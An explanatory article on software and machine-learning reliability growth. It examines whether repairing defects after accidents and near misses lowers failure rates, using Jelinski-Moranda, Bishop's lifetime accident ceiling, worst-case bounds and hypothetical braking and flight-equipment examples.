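# Does fixing defects after accidents and near misses make complex and machine-learning systems safer?

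## What repair after a failure is meant to achieve

When an engineered system fails, its makers usually look for the cause, correct it and put the system back into use. Airlines, carmakers and nuclear operators work this way, and so do companies that sell machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. All of them expect each correction to make the next failure less likely. Reliability engineers have studied that expectation with statistical models since the 1960s, and they disagree about how far it holds.

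In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer has sold several thousand cars with an automatic braking program. One night, the program in one car fails to detect a trailer stopped across an unlit road. A separate short-range sensor, with its own circuit to the brakes, stops the car a metre from the trailer. Engineers read the car's log, find that the program ignores large, flat, stationary objects because it classifies them as road signs, and correct the rule. A month later, every car receives the update.

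The bad rule is a *defect*, which much of the literature calls a *fault*. A defect is a flaw in a design, program, requirement or trained model that can cause a failure in some circumstances. This one was in every car when it was sold, but it caused no failure until one of the cars met a trailer at that angle. Failing to recognise the trailer was a *dangerous failure*, meaning behaviour that departs from what the system should do and could cause harm if nothing else intervened. The event was a *near miss* because the car stopped in time; a collision would have made it an *accident*. The short-range sensor served as a *monitor*, which is any separate check, automatic or human, that can stop a dangerous failure from becoming an accident.

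*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2013) counts a failure when software departs from its specification. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also includes departures from behaviour that people expect but have not written down. This wider definition is more useful for safety. If the written specification had told the program to ignore large flat objects, the car would have ignored the trailer without failing by Pai's definition.

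*Exposure* is the amount of use over which failures could occur, measured in hours, miles or demands (occasions when the system has to act, such as an emergency shutdown). The *failure rate*, λ, is the expected number of dangerous failures divided by exposure. A count that ignores exposure can mislead. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, found that four companies testing driverless cars in California ranked differently by cumulative events than by events per mile.

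### Three claims about one repair

After the update, someone at the manufacturer will probably say that the cars are now safer. That could mean any of the following:

- The trailer failure will not happen again.
- The overall failure rate has fallen.
- Total accidents over the life of the fleet will stay below some number.

People often treat these aims as one, though each needs its own evidence. Suppose the fleet drives 10 million miles a year and the program's defects cause an average of ten dangerous failures a year, one of them from the trailer defect.

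| Expected dangerous failures a year | Before the update | After a clean repair | After a repair with a side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trailer defect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other original defects | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| New defect | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 11 |

In the right-hand column, the corrected rule also makes the program brake hard for overhead gantries, sometimes with a lorry close behind. Engineers call introducing a new fault during a repair *fault reinjection*. The failure rate rises by a tenth, even though the manufacturer can truthfully report that no car will miss a trailer that way again. Even the repair that introduces no new fault lowers the rate by only a tenth, because the trailer defect caused a small share of the failures.

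The lifetime total also depends on exposure and on the monitor. Suppose the repair is clean, and sales then double the fleet's mileage. The rate falls from 1.0 to 0.9 per million miles, but the fleet now has 18 dangerous failures a year instead of ten. If the monitor stops 99 of every 100 failures, an accident happens about every five and a half years on average, compared with every ten years before the repair.

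A falling failure rate also does not guarantee a limit on the total number of failures. A fleet might have ten failures in its first million miles, ten more in the next two million, ten more in the next four million, and so on. The rate halves at each stage, but the total grows without limit as long as the fleet keeps driving. The total has a limit only if the rate falls faster than this or the fleet is retired.

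### Why a design defect is unlike a worn part

Replacing a worn brake pad restores one car. Pads on the other cars keep wearing, and the new pad will eventually wear out too. In a large fleet of mixed ages, worn pads turn up at a fairly steady rate, so a constant failure rate λ is a reasonable approximation. The expected number of failures is λ multiplied by exposure, so it grows for as long as the fleet runs.

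Software does not wear out, as the National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) points out in its account of American defence systems. Software defects are design mistakes that every copy shares, so a single correction removes a defect from all of them once every copy has the update. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, concludes that a safety argument about software should not rest on a fixed failure rate, because in the best case each defect causes only one failure across the entire fleet. He thinks the same reasoning should apply to design mistakes in hardware and to mistaken requirements, since engineers can correct those too.

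Describing failures caused by design defects still requires probability. Engineers call these failures "systematic", in contrast to "random" hardware failures, but Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds those terms very misleading. A program that failed on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the defect, but nobody knows when such an input will next arrive. So between repairs the braking program still has a failure rate, and it makes sense to treat that rate as constant only while the cars' use stays the same. If the manufacturer sells the cars in a country where trailers look different, the rate may change even though the program has not.

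Littlewood adds that some design failures depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer were doing at the time. Engineers struggle to reproduce these failures and may never find the defects behind them.

What counts as removing a defect is less clear in a machine-learning system. Pan and colleagues count retraining, a revised policy and tighter limits on a system's permitted actions as repairs. Tightening a limit is much like editing a rule. Retraining, however, changes a neural network's numerical weights, which may number in the billions, and Bloomfield and Rushby stress that engineers lack a detailed understanding of how such a network produces its outputs. After retraining, engineers can check that the model now recognises the trailer, but they cannot locate the flaw and show that it is gone.

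### The Jelinski-Moranda model

*Reliability growth* is the fall in the failure rate as engineers find and remove defects. One of the first models of it for software, and about the simplest, goes back to Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*. Its assumptions, which Pai sets out in a short list, amount to these:

- The program starts with a fixed number of defects, N.
- Every defect has the same constant failure rate, φ, so each is equally likely to cause the next failure.
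- Failures are independent of one another, and the waiting times between them follow an exponential distribution (the chance of a failure in the next hour does not depend on how long ago the last one was).
- Engineers remove the responsible defect immediately, at its first failure.
- The removal introduces no new defect.

After i − 1 repairs, N − i + 1 defects remain, so the failure rate while the system waits for its i-th failure is

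λᵢ = (N − i + 1)φ.

Every repair therefore lowers the failure rate by the same amount, φ. The expected number of failures by time t is N(1 − e^(−φt)), and the expected failure rate at time t is Nφe^(−φt).

If N = 10 and φ = 1 per year, the program starts with a failure rate of ten a year, and the average wait for the first failure is about five weeks. After one year, the engineers can expect to have seen 6.3 failures, and the expected rate has fallen to 3.7 a year. After three years, it is 0.5 a year. After the ninth repair, the tenth and last defect takes an average of one year to cause a failure.

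Under these assumptions, all the claims about the trailer update are true together. The failure cannot recur because its defect is gone, the rate has fallen by exactly φ, and the total number of failures can never exceed N. This may be partly why people find the claims hard to keep apart, but they rely on different assumptions. If defects differ in size, a repair still lowers the rate, but by an unknown amount. If repairs can add defects, the rate may rise and the total number of failures may exceed N.

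The model has a poor record on real data. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, applied it to failure records that John Musa had collected at Bell Labs. In almost every data set they had analysed, it predicted better reliability than the program went on to show. In the most striking case, a program known as System 3, the standard method of fitting the model kept estimating from the 25th failure onwards that N equalled the number of defects already removed. This implied that no defects remained, but each time the program failed again.

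The poor predictions are partly due to the fitting method, maximum likelihood. It picks the values of N and φ that make the observed data most probable, and it estimates N badly when the data come from early in debugging. Littlewood and Sofer kept almost the same repair rule, changed the statistics, and got better predictions on all the data sets they compared. They still doubted the rule, because even after a repair that certainly worked, engineers do not know whether they have removed a large defect or a small one.

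### Why a quiet period proves little

Suppose three months pass without a dangerous failure after the trailer update is released. If failures occur at random at an average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a period t is e^(−λt). At ten failures a year, the chance of seeing none in three months is e^(−2.5), or about 8%, so their absence would be decent evidence that something had improved.

Few people would put up with a safety-critical system that was expected to fail once a year, yet even at that rate the chance of going three months without a failure is e^(−0.25), about 78%. A repair that achieved nothing would therefore usually look successful for its first three months. When failures are rare, a period without them normally follows a repair, whether or not the repair worked.

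If someone first thought the repair was equally likely to have removed all of the risk or none of it, those three quiet months should raise their estimate that it worked from 50% to 56%. If the repair was useless, the chance of seeing no failures would fall to 5% only after three years. Partial success is even harder to detect. If the repair had halved the failure rate, the chance of three quiet months would be 88%, and observing one such period would hardly distinguish that from the 78% chance after a useless repair.

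Littlewood proposes a strict rule for safety-critical software: treat a repaired program as a new one, and count only the failure-free use since the last repair. To be 99% confident that the average time to failure is at least 10,000 hours, a little over a year, testers need about 46,000 hours without a failure. To be equally confident that a shutdown system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, they need about 4,600 successful demands in a row. He also gives a rule of thumb from his work with Lorenzo Strigini that a system that has run for some period without failing, such as three months, has an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

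This standard leaves out much of what engineers know. For example, they may have reproduced the trailer failure and seen the corrected program brake for the trailer. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the even-odds rule applies only when there is no other information. If prior analysis justifies 95% confidence that a system has no faults, they say, a failure-free run supports expecting another run ten times as long. That is a fair reply where such analysis exists, but replaying the trailer scene gives engineers evidence about the trailer and very little about gantries. Littlewood counts failure-free time from zero after a repair because a bad repair can raise the failure rate by any amount, and failures from before the repair don't show whether it has.

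Larger samples do not always show whether failures have become less frequent, either. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode, not crashes) from the California tests between December 2017 and November 2019. Under the simplest random-arrival model, Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month, with a standard error of about one percentage point. But the monthly counts varied more than that model allows, and accounting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI still showed a decline, and Zoox's was flat. If dangerous failures cluster in the same way, quiet spells are more common than the formula implies, and 78% is too low.

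### Four views of repair

Peter Bishop, a safety engineer at City University in London, argues that repair limits the total number of accidents. He gives the conditions in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers: a fallback usually prevents disaster, dangerous faults are few, and engineers who find a fault will probably fix it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept his argument.

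Littlewood argues that repair has diminishing returns, because the defects that cause the most failures tend to be found first, and those that remain rarely cause failures.

According to the National Research Council report, fixes sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability does not improve steadily as a program matures. Littlewood has the same concern about cases where safety is at stake.

The sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineer Nancy Leveson argue that many accidents in complex systems come from unforeseen interactions among parts that each work as specified, so there is no defect to remove. Bloomfield and Rushby classify Chernobyl and the loss of Air France flight 447 either as accidents of this kind or as cases where a faulty part set off a wider failure through such interactions.

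Bishop and Littlewood can both be right, since a failure rate that falls more and more slowly may still produce a limited total number of failures. Perrow and Leveson are harder to reconcile with Bishop, because his ceiling is proportional to the number of dangerous defects, and it is not obvious what to count as a defect in an accident where every part worked as intended.

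## The case that repair limits total accidents

Testing cannot show that safety-critical software is as safe as the rules require, and Bishop offers repair as a way to close the gap. Realistic tests can show that a program fails dangerously at most about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, but aviation standards allow a single aircraft function only one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If every critical system on an airliner were only as safe as tests can prove, there could be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year, assuming 100 such systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year worldwide. When Bishop wrote, there were around 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes, including pilot error.

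So airliners do much better than anyone can demonstrate before they enter service. Part of the reason is that backup equipment and pilots usually cope when a program fails, but Bishop puts a limit on how much they help. Studies of programs written independently to do the same job suggest that such duplication cuts dangerous failures by a factor of 100 at most, and a pilot under stress might contribute another factor of ten. If one failure in 1,000 therefore becomes an accident, a program that tests have shown to fail at most once in 10,000 hours causes at most one accident in 10 million hours, a limit still a hundred times worse than the standard.

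He finds the usual ways of covering the remainder unconvincing. Very little evidence supports the claim that following the strictest level of the international standard IEC 61508 produces software with a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but few systems have been built that way, and the specification may be wrong.

### Counting failures instead of hours

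Bishop starts with a single defect. Each time it causes a failure, engineers diagnose it with probability p_diag and, having diagnosed it, repair it correctly with probability p_repair. The chance that a failure leads to a successful fix is therefore

p_fix = p_diag × p_repair.

If p_fix is 0.5, the defect has a 50% chance of going after its first failure, a 25% chance of going after its second, and so on. The average number of failures is the sum of n × p_fix × (1 − p_fix)ⁿ⁻¹ over n = 1, 2, 3 and upwards. That sum equals 1/p_fix, or two failures in this case. A program with N dangerous defects should then have at most N/p_fix failures on average, however long it stays in use. If a fraction p_acc of those failures become accidents,

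expected lifetime accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix.

Suppose the braking program in the hypothetical cars has ten dangerous defects when it goes on sale, engineers find and fix the defect responsible after half of all failures, and the short-range sensor prevents 99 out of 100 failures from causing an accident. The manufacturer should then expect no more than 20 dangerous failures and 0.2 accidents over the life of the fleet. Without repairs, the cars would have an accident about every ten years for as long as people drove them.

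The formula doesn't include the failure rate λ or the number of cars, because a defect's survival depends on how many chances engineers have had to remove it, and each failure gives them one. Doubling the fleet makes failures come twice as fast, but engineers still need the same number of chances to remove the defect. The same is true if a program fails ten times as often as its makers estimated.

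This result is more general than the ceiling in the Jelinski-Moranda model, where p_fix is always 1, because it allows for failed repairs and defects of any size. It also shows that if a fleet has ten more failures every time its mileage doubles, without end, then either the supply of defects is unlimited or some of them never get fixed.

The cancellation works only if every copy stops running after a failure until the attempted fix is complete. Otherwise the same defect can cause more failures while engineers work on it, and a larger or less reliable fleet will have more of these failures.

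### What a delayed fix costs

Most operators do not ground a fleet after every dangerous failure. Bishop allows for this by multiplying the ceiling by a factor k. Let τ(t) be the total hours that all copies have run by calendar time t. Let t′ be the time by which the fleet would have had N/p_fix failures, so that λτ(t′) = N/p_fix, and let Δt be the time that engineers need to diagnose and repair a defect. Then, provided that the fleet's use is steady or growing,

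k ≤ τ(t′ + Δt) / τ(t′).

The fleet may have all the failures it would have had with instant fixes, plus those that happen during one extra period of length Δt. The delay counts only once because engineers investigate each failure as it happens, even while an earlier investigation is still open. For several defects, Bishop makes the conservative assumption that they all fail together and engineers can fix only one at a time.

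Bishop's worked example is an imaginary piece of flight equipment. The maker sells ten units a month, and each runs 60% of the time. The software has one dangerous defect (N = 1), which causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average (λ = 10⁻⁴). One failure in 1,000 becomes an accident. He sets p_fix at 0.1 because failures happen in the air and engineers have to reconstruct them later from recorded data. He expects a competent support team to repair almost anything it has diagnosed, so nearly all the difficulty lies in diagnosis.

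If the aircraft stay on the ground during each attempted fix, these values give ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. If they keep flying and a fix takes one month, the totals rise to 13 failures and 0.013 accidents. A two-month delay gives 17 and 0.017, and a three-month delay gives 21 and 0.021. Ten failures take 100,000 flying hours, which a fleet growing at this pace flies in just under seven months. In the next three months it flies slightly more than another 100,000 hours because more aircraft are in service, so k is about two.

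Bishop then divides the 0.021 accidents by five years of flying, which he puts at around 16 million hours, and gets a mean rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. Without repairs, the rate would stay at 10⁻⁷. He concludes that repair lowers the accident rate by two orders of magnitude and that a repair delay of one month would bring it below the 10⁻⁹ target.

There seems to be a slip here. His own formula for the growth of the fleet gives about 7.9 million hours in five years, and one gets 16 million only by leaving out a division by two. The accident totals above are unaffected, but the mean rates roughly double:

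| Failure rate λ (per hour) | Accidents per hour, no fixing | With fixing, as Bishop gives it | With fixing, over 7.9 million hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

All these figures assume a three-month delay before each fix. With the corrected hours, repair improves the middle case by a factor of about 40, and even instant fixes would leave the mean rate slightly above the target after five years. This only slightly weakens the argument, because the total number of accidents is limited while flight hours keep growing. The mean rate therefore keeps falling, and with steady sales it would drop below 10⁻⁹ well within ten years.

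The table also supports Bishop's 2016 remark to the mailing list that a starting failure rate of 10⁻⁵ or even 10⁻³ makes little difference to safety in the long run. The software in the first row is a hundred times worse than the software in the last, but with fixing, its mean accident rate is only four or five times higher.

Repair helps least when the software is already very reliable or the fleet is small. At λ = 10⁻⁶, the same fleet would have about eight failures in five years without any repairs. That is already below the ceiling of ten, so the ceiling is of no use to the operator.

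### What a tenfold improvement buys

Since lifetime accidents depend on N × p_acc / (p_diag × p_repair), a tenfold improvement in any one of these quantities should cut accidents tenfold. Bishop suggests that designers compare the cost of improving each one. Raising p_diag by sending extra data to an aircraft's flight recorder might cost less than lowering N by checking the code further. A backup built on different technology might double the cost of the system but lower p_acc by several orders of magnitude.

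In the flight-equipment example, nine times out of ten, engineers don't find the defect after a dangerous failure. If better recordings let them find it every time, the expected number of failures falls from ten to one, and the expected number of accidents falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Cutting the chance that the defect exists from certainty to one in ten gives the same result, but that could be much harder for testers, since this defect has already survived the equivalent of a year of realistic flight testing.

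These options are equally good only when the fleet stops for each fix. With a three-month delay and perfect diagnosis, the first failure comes after about two months, and the growing fleet has nearly five more failures while engineers prepare the correction. Expected accidents fall from 0.021 to about 0.006, less than a fourfold reduction. A tenfold better backup still cuts them tenfold, to 0.002, because it works on every failure, including those during the delay. Better diagnosis therefore provides its full benefit only if the fix is quick or operation pauses.

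Slower growth also helps, and Bishop mentions restricting use during a trial period. If the maker sold five units a month instead of ten, a three-month delay would raise the expected failures from 10 to 17 rather than to 21.

### What has to be true

Bishop considers the numbers in the example realistic, but they are all estimates, none taken from a real fleet, and he asks for research to measure them. N is probably the hardest to measure, because tests can put an upper limit on how often a program fails but do not reveal how many defects are responsible. He suggests estimating N from similar systems already in service, for example by counting the corrections that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has ordered.

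N has to include mistakes in the specification as well as in the code. If it does, the ceiling holds even when testers work from a mistaken specification. They will miss whatever it leaves out, so their estimate of λ may be far too low, but λ does not affect the ceiling if the fleet stops for fixes. Bishop also claims that the argument is insensitive to changes in how people use a system. That is true of a change that makes existing defects cause failures more often. But some changes make harmless features of a design dangerous, and an estimate of N made before such a change will be too low.

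The formula also depends on somebody recording each near miss and an engineer investigating it. Suppose the operator of the flight equipment investigated only accidents. Each accident would then give the engineers a one-in-ten chance of a fix, so the expected number of accidents would be N/p_fix, which is ten, a thousand times the 0.01 expected when near misses are investigated too. The backup would postpone the accidents without reducing their eventual number.

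In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) restate the lifetime ceiling and similarly say that it depends on the number of defects and on how well monitoring leads engineers to a defect before it causes an accident.

Another assumption is that every failure gives engineers the same chance of a fix. This is pessimistic in one respect, since engineers have more evidence after a few similar failures. But some defects are much harder to find than others, as Littlewood points out about failures that nobody can reproduce. Suppose one defect has a 19% chance of a fix after each failure and another has a 1% chance. Putting the average chance, 10%, into the formula gives 20 expected failures in total, but the first defect will cause about five on average and the second 100. If engineers can never find a particular defect, there is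 no limit to the number of failures it can cause. p_acc can also differ between defects, because a monitor may miss every failure from one defect while catching all the others.

Bishop also assumes that a failed repair leaves the failure rate unchanged and that no repair adds a new defect. He calls these assumptions "quite strong". If a botched repair leaves a fault in the same piece of code, he would count it as the old defect and lower p_fix to match. A new defect elsewhere requires an extra term in the formula. If repairs add defects as fast as they remove them, the ceiling disappears.

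Bishop has since become more cautious about this assumption. He and his colleagues warn that nobody can take it for granted that attempts to remove defects will make failures less likely in machine-learning systems, or in mature and very complex conventional ones. Repairs might bring diminishing returns, or the probability of failure might rise and fall with no clear trend. Bishop and his colleagues offer no data for either possibility. Even so, given his caution, his ceiling on total accidents should not be read as a claim that retraining a neural network works like correcting a line of code.

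Later statistical work on driverless cars faces the same difficulty. Bishop and colleagues say that safe driving by an earlier version can count in favour of the current one if engineers convincingly show that the changes did not make the vehicle less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that also carries evidence across a change, assuming that the change was an improvement. This is less strict than Littlewood's rule of counting from zero after every repair. But the method cannot settle the dispute over whether the change was an improvement, because it assumes that it was.

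### Who bears the early risk

The ceiling applies to the fleet's whole lifetime, and the danger is concentrated at the start. In the example with a three-month delay, the defect survives on average for at most about 210,000 of the fleet's 7.9 million flying hours, or less than 3%. During those hours the equipment causes accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target, and afterwards it causes none. The mean rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is correct for the fleet over its lifetime, but it is not the risk on any individual flight.

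Bishop acknowledges that early users could face greater risk and that neither safety standards nor regulators accept this type of argument. He suggests giving it a supporting role. The maker would argue mainly that the critical parts of the software contain no dangerous defects, and would add that even if this is wrong, there is a 98% chance that the software never causes an accident. This seems reasonable, because a regulator who doubts the main claim would at least learn how much harm to expect if it is false.

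Conventional certification does not spare early users either. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine a new aircraft for which the maker claims at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flights. An assessor is 99% confident in the claim and thinks that, if it is wrong, the true figure could be as bad as one in 1,000. The assessor's upper limit on the risk of the next flight is then

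0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

Almost all of this comes from the 1% of doubt, and claiming a stricter limit with the same 99% confidence would not reduce that doubt. Accident-free flights reduce it slowly. In another of their examples, an assessor who is 80% confident in a limit of 10⁻⁵ has to see 1,000 accident-free flights before believing even 10⁻⁴. So the first passengers on a certified aircraft may also run a risk much greater than the official figure.

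One response is to start with a small fleet. Bishop and colleagues (2022) use a method they call "confidence bootstrapping" to work out how fast a fleet of driverless vehicles can grow while the chance of a mishap stays within an agreed limit. For a vehicle doing a simple job on a closed site, such as a mine, they suppose that assessors begin 92% confident that it can never have a mishap. Five vehicles run for two years without one, and the maker then adds ten a month. At that point the assessors can be 95% confident of another ten months without a mishap. If the maker adds only three a month for the first year, that mishap-free period never falls below about 15 months.

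This method manages the risk before anything has gone wrong. A single mishap destroys the confidence built up until then, and Bishop and colleagues say they have not yet extended the method to systems that have had a few mishaps. The 2013 argument applies from the first failure onwards, so the two could complement each other, but nobody in this line of work seems to have combined them in one calculation.

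In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, rejects pure bootstrapping from test mileage because he thinks it exposes other road users to undue risk. He argues that releasing software updates in phases has the same problem. He is criticising the inference from a run without mishaps, which Bishop's ceiling does not use. But his objection that other road users bear the risk also applies to repair, perhaps more strongly, because the ceiling assumes that failures will happen.

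Bloomfield and Rushby defend bootstrapping when it begins from well-founded confidence in the design. They say Koopman accepts it on that condition, and they concede that early adopters face more risk than later ones. They consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable from the first day and only the estimate of it improves. The same defence would cover Bishop's flight equipment only if regulators considered a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour tolerable for a while, which current aviation standards do not allow.

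### Bloomfield and Rushby's endorsement

The 2025 revision of Bloomfield and Rushby's report on the assurance of AI systems nevertheless supports repair in service and describes civil aviation as a working example. The rules forbid any design in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe, so most failures should leave survivors and evidence. Airlines must report incidents promptly, and investigators look for causes without seeking to assign blame. The FAA then issues Airworthiness Directives, which order operators to correct a fault or work around it. In extreme cases it grounds the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and 2020.

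They take Bishop's model as a description of this practice. They say that, on plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. An imperfect repair here means one that fails to remove its defect. The model does not cover repairs that create a defect elsewhere.

Bishop's condition that a fallback usually prevents disaster was not met in the 737 MAX. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute its fatal crashes to designers who had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor, which measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. The aircraft had no reliable fallback for this failure. Repair may well have prevented further crashes, but much of the information that prompted it came from accidents instead of near misses.

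Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for warning signs milder than a near miss. If a driverless car should stay a metre away from pedestrians, its maker can have every car record each time it comes closer. One car that does so often may have a dirty sensor. Frequent violations across the fleet suggest a flaw in the design or in the argument for its safety. Engineers call such measurements *safety performance indicators*. In Bishop's terms, they give engineers extra chances to find a defect with few or no accidents, so engineers might remove it before it causes even one dangerous failure.

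### Accidents that nobody can undo

Bloomfield and Rushby think learning from failure suits new technologies where some failures are acceptable and people can learn by doing. They do not think it directly suits systems that are "too important to fail", where the harm would be existential, irreversible or otherwise very serious for society. They are discussing recovery from failure in general and do not mention Bishop's model at that point, but the limit applies to his model too. In their 2024 paper, they give the loss of secret information as an example of irreversible harm, since engineers can close the leak afterwards but cannot make the information secret again.

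The ceiling gives no special weight to such harm, because it counts an expected number of accidents and treats them all alike. What matters with an irreversible accident is whether it happens before the fix. For one defect, in a fleet that stops after every failure, the chance that it does is

p_acc / (p_acc + (1 − p_acc) × p_fix).

With Bishop's values this comes to about 1%. The model can therefore be applied to irreversible accidents, and many people might accept its answer for a single aircraft part, but they would not accept it for a disaster on the scale of a society. Bloomfield and Rushby speculate that existential risks might require a failure rate of around 10⁻¹², which is 100,000 times lower than the initial accident rate of Bishop's equipment.

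The result also depends on having near misses to learn from. If half of all dangerous failures became accidents and p_fix stayed at 0.1, the chance of an accident before the fix would be 91%. If every dangerous failure were a catastrophe, the first one would come before any repair, and the only protection would be to prevent it. For systems that could fail this way, Bloomfield and Rushby propose using the same monitoring methods to detect early warnings and near misses, so that people can impose controls before the system reaches a critical stage of development or deployment. This works only if warning signs appear early enough and people are willing to stop when they see them.

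## The case that returns diminish

Repairing a system after failures fixes its defects in the order in which they cause trouble. A defect that makes a program fail every week will probably be found within a month, while one that makes it fail once a century may still be there when the program is retired. Early repairs therefore tend to remove a lot of risk and later ones only a little, even if every repair is perfect.

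Suppose the braking program in the hypothetical cars has four dangerous defects, which cause 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 failures per million miles, and engineers remove each one at its first failure. A defect with failure rate λ is still present after t million miles with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is λe^(−λt).

| Defect's own rate (failures per million miles) | Expected contribution after 1 million miles | After 10 million | After 100 million |
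| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | less than 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | less than 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.037 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0037 |
| Total (11.11 at the start) | 0.47 | 0.046 | 0.0037 |

The rate falls by 10.6 over the first million miles, by 0.4 over the next nine million, and by 0.04 over the next 90 million. At each stage, most of the remaining risk comes from the defect that causes about one failure in the distance driven so far.

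Real test records can look worse than this. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used test data from a command and control system to estimate its average time to the next failure after each batch of repairs. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They caution that this is one program and one statistical model, but say they have seen the same pattern consistently in their work.

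### The N/(et) bound

Engineers cannot measure the failure rate of a defect they have not yet found. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), get round this by assuming the worst possible value. A defect with a very high rate has almost certainly gone by time t, and one with a very low rate hardly matters, so the worst case lies somewhere between them. The derivative of λe^(−λt) with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. At that rate the contribution is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No defect can contribute more than this on average, so for N defects

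expected failure rate after exposure t ≤ N/(et).

With ten defects and a million hours of use, the limit is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. Lowering it to the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ would take about 3.7 billion hours. The world's airliners together would need some 74 years to fly that long, at the 50 million hours a year that Bishop assumed. Each tenfold reduction in this guaranteed limit requires ten times as many hours of use.

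The derivation allows defects to cause failures at different rates but otherwise makes much the same assumptions as the Jelinski-Moranda model. If a defect has to cause d failures before engineers correct it, the limit becomes Nd/(et). In Bishop's flight-equipment example, where one failure in ten led to a fix, d would be ten and the required exposure would be ten times longer.

The limit also applies to an average over many possible programs. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) gives the example of a single defect with the worst possible rate, 1/t. The defect has a 63% chance of being gone, which makes the failure rate zero, and a 37% chance of still being there, which makes the rate 2.7 times the limit.

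In their 1996 paper, Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several sets of failure records. In an experiment with three programs that contained 31 distinct defects, most times between failures were at least as long as the limit implied. Telephone exchange software sometimes did more than ten times better than the limit, but its reliability dropped when operators installed exchanges at new sites, perhaps because different use exposed different defects. These comparisons support the general shape of the curve, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast it, because N was based on the defects eventually found, in some cases with 50% added for those still hidden.

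Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of N, the number of defects at the start. By the 130th failure, the command and control system had run for about 70 times its estimated average time to failure. If Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions held, it started with at least roughly 190 defects, so at least 60 remained.

### Why defects differ so much

The bound is usually far too pessimistic, because most defects have rates well away from 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, attribute the spread in rates to the way programs branch. A piece of code may run only if a series of earlier decisions all go a certain way, so how often it runs is the product of many probabilities. Code that depends on ten decisions runs about once in 1,000 executions if each goes the required way half the time, but only once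 in ten billion if each does so one time in ten.

A quantity that is the product of many independent factors tends towards a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield checked this on a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The execution frequencies of its parts and the failure rates of its known defects were both close to log-normal.

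Mullen estimated how widely failure rates vary among the defects in seven operating-system products made by IBM and Stratus. The spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the failure rate, ranged from about 2.6 to 3.5. If σ is 3, the 1% of defects with the highest failure rates cause about three-quarters of all failures, and rates among the middle two-thirds of defects differ by a factor of up to 400.

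Knowing that the distribution is log-normal lets Bishop and Bloomfield replace e in the bound with σ√(2π), which makes the bound two or three times lower for complex software. The bound is still proportional to N/t, so a further tenfold improvement requires ten times the exposure.

### Adams and the fixes not worth installing

Edward Adams's *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984) examines what this spread means for users of IBM's software. A customer who hears of a newly discovered defect can install the fix at once, which Adams calls preventive service, or wait until the defect causes trouble on their own machine. Installing the fix early may prevent problems, but it takes work and may introduce new defects.

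Adams used records of problems in several products to estimate how failure rates varied between defects. Littlewood and Strigini report that in his data about a third of the defects each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Mullen later found that a log-normal distribution fitted the records better than the power law Adams had used, but under both distributions the rates vary enormously between defects.

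Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from removing a relatively small number of defects that cause failures at high rates, which users find early in the software's life. He thought that once the code has had hundreds of months of use, the typical customer should leave most newly found defects alone until they cause a problem.

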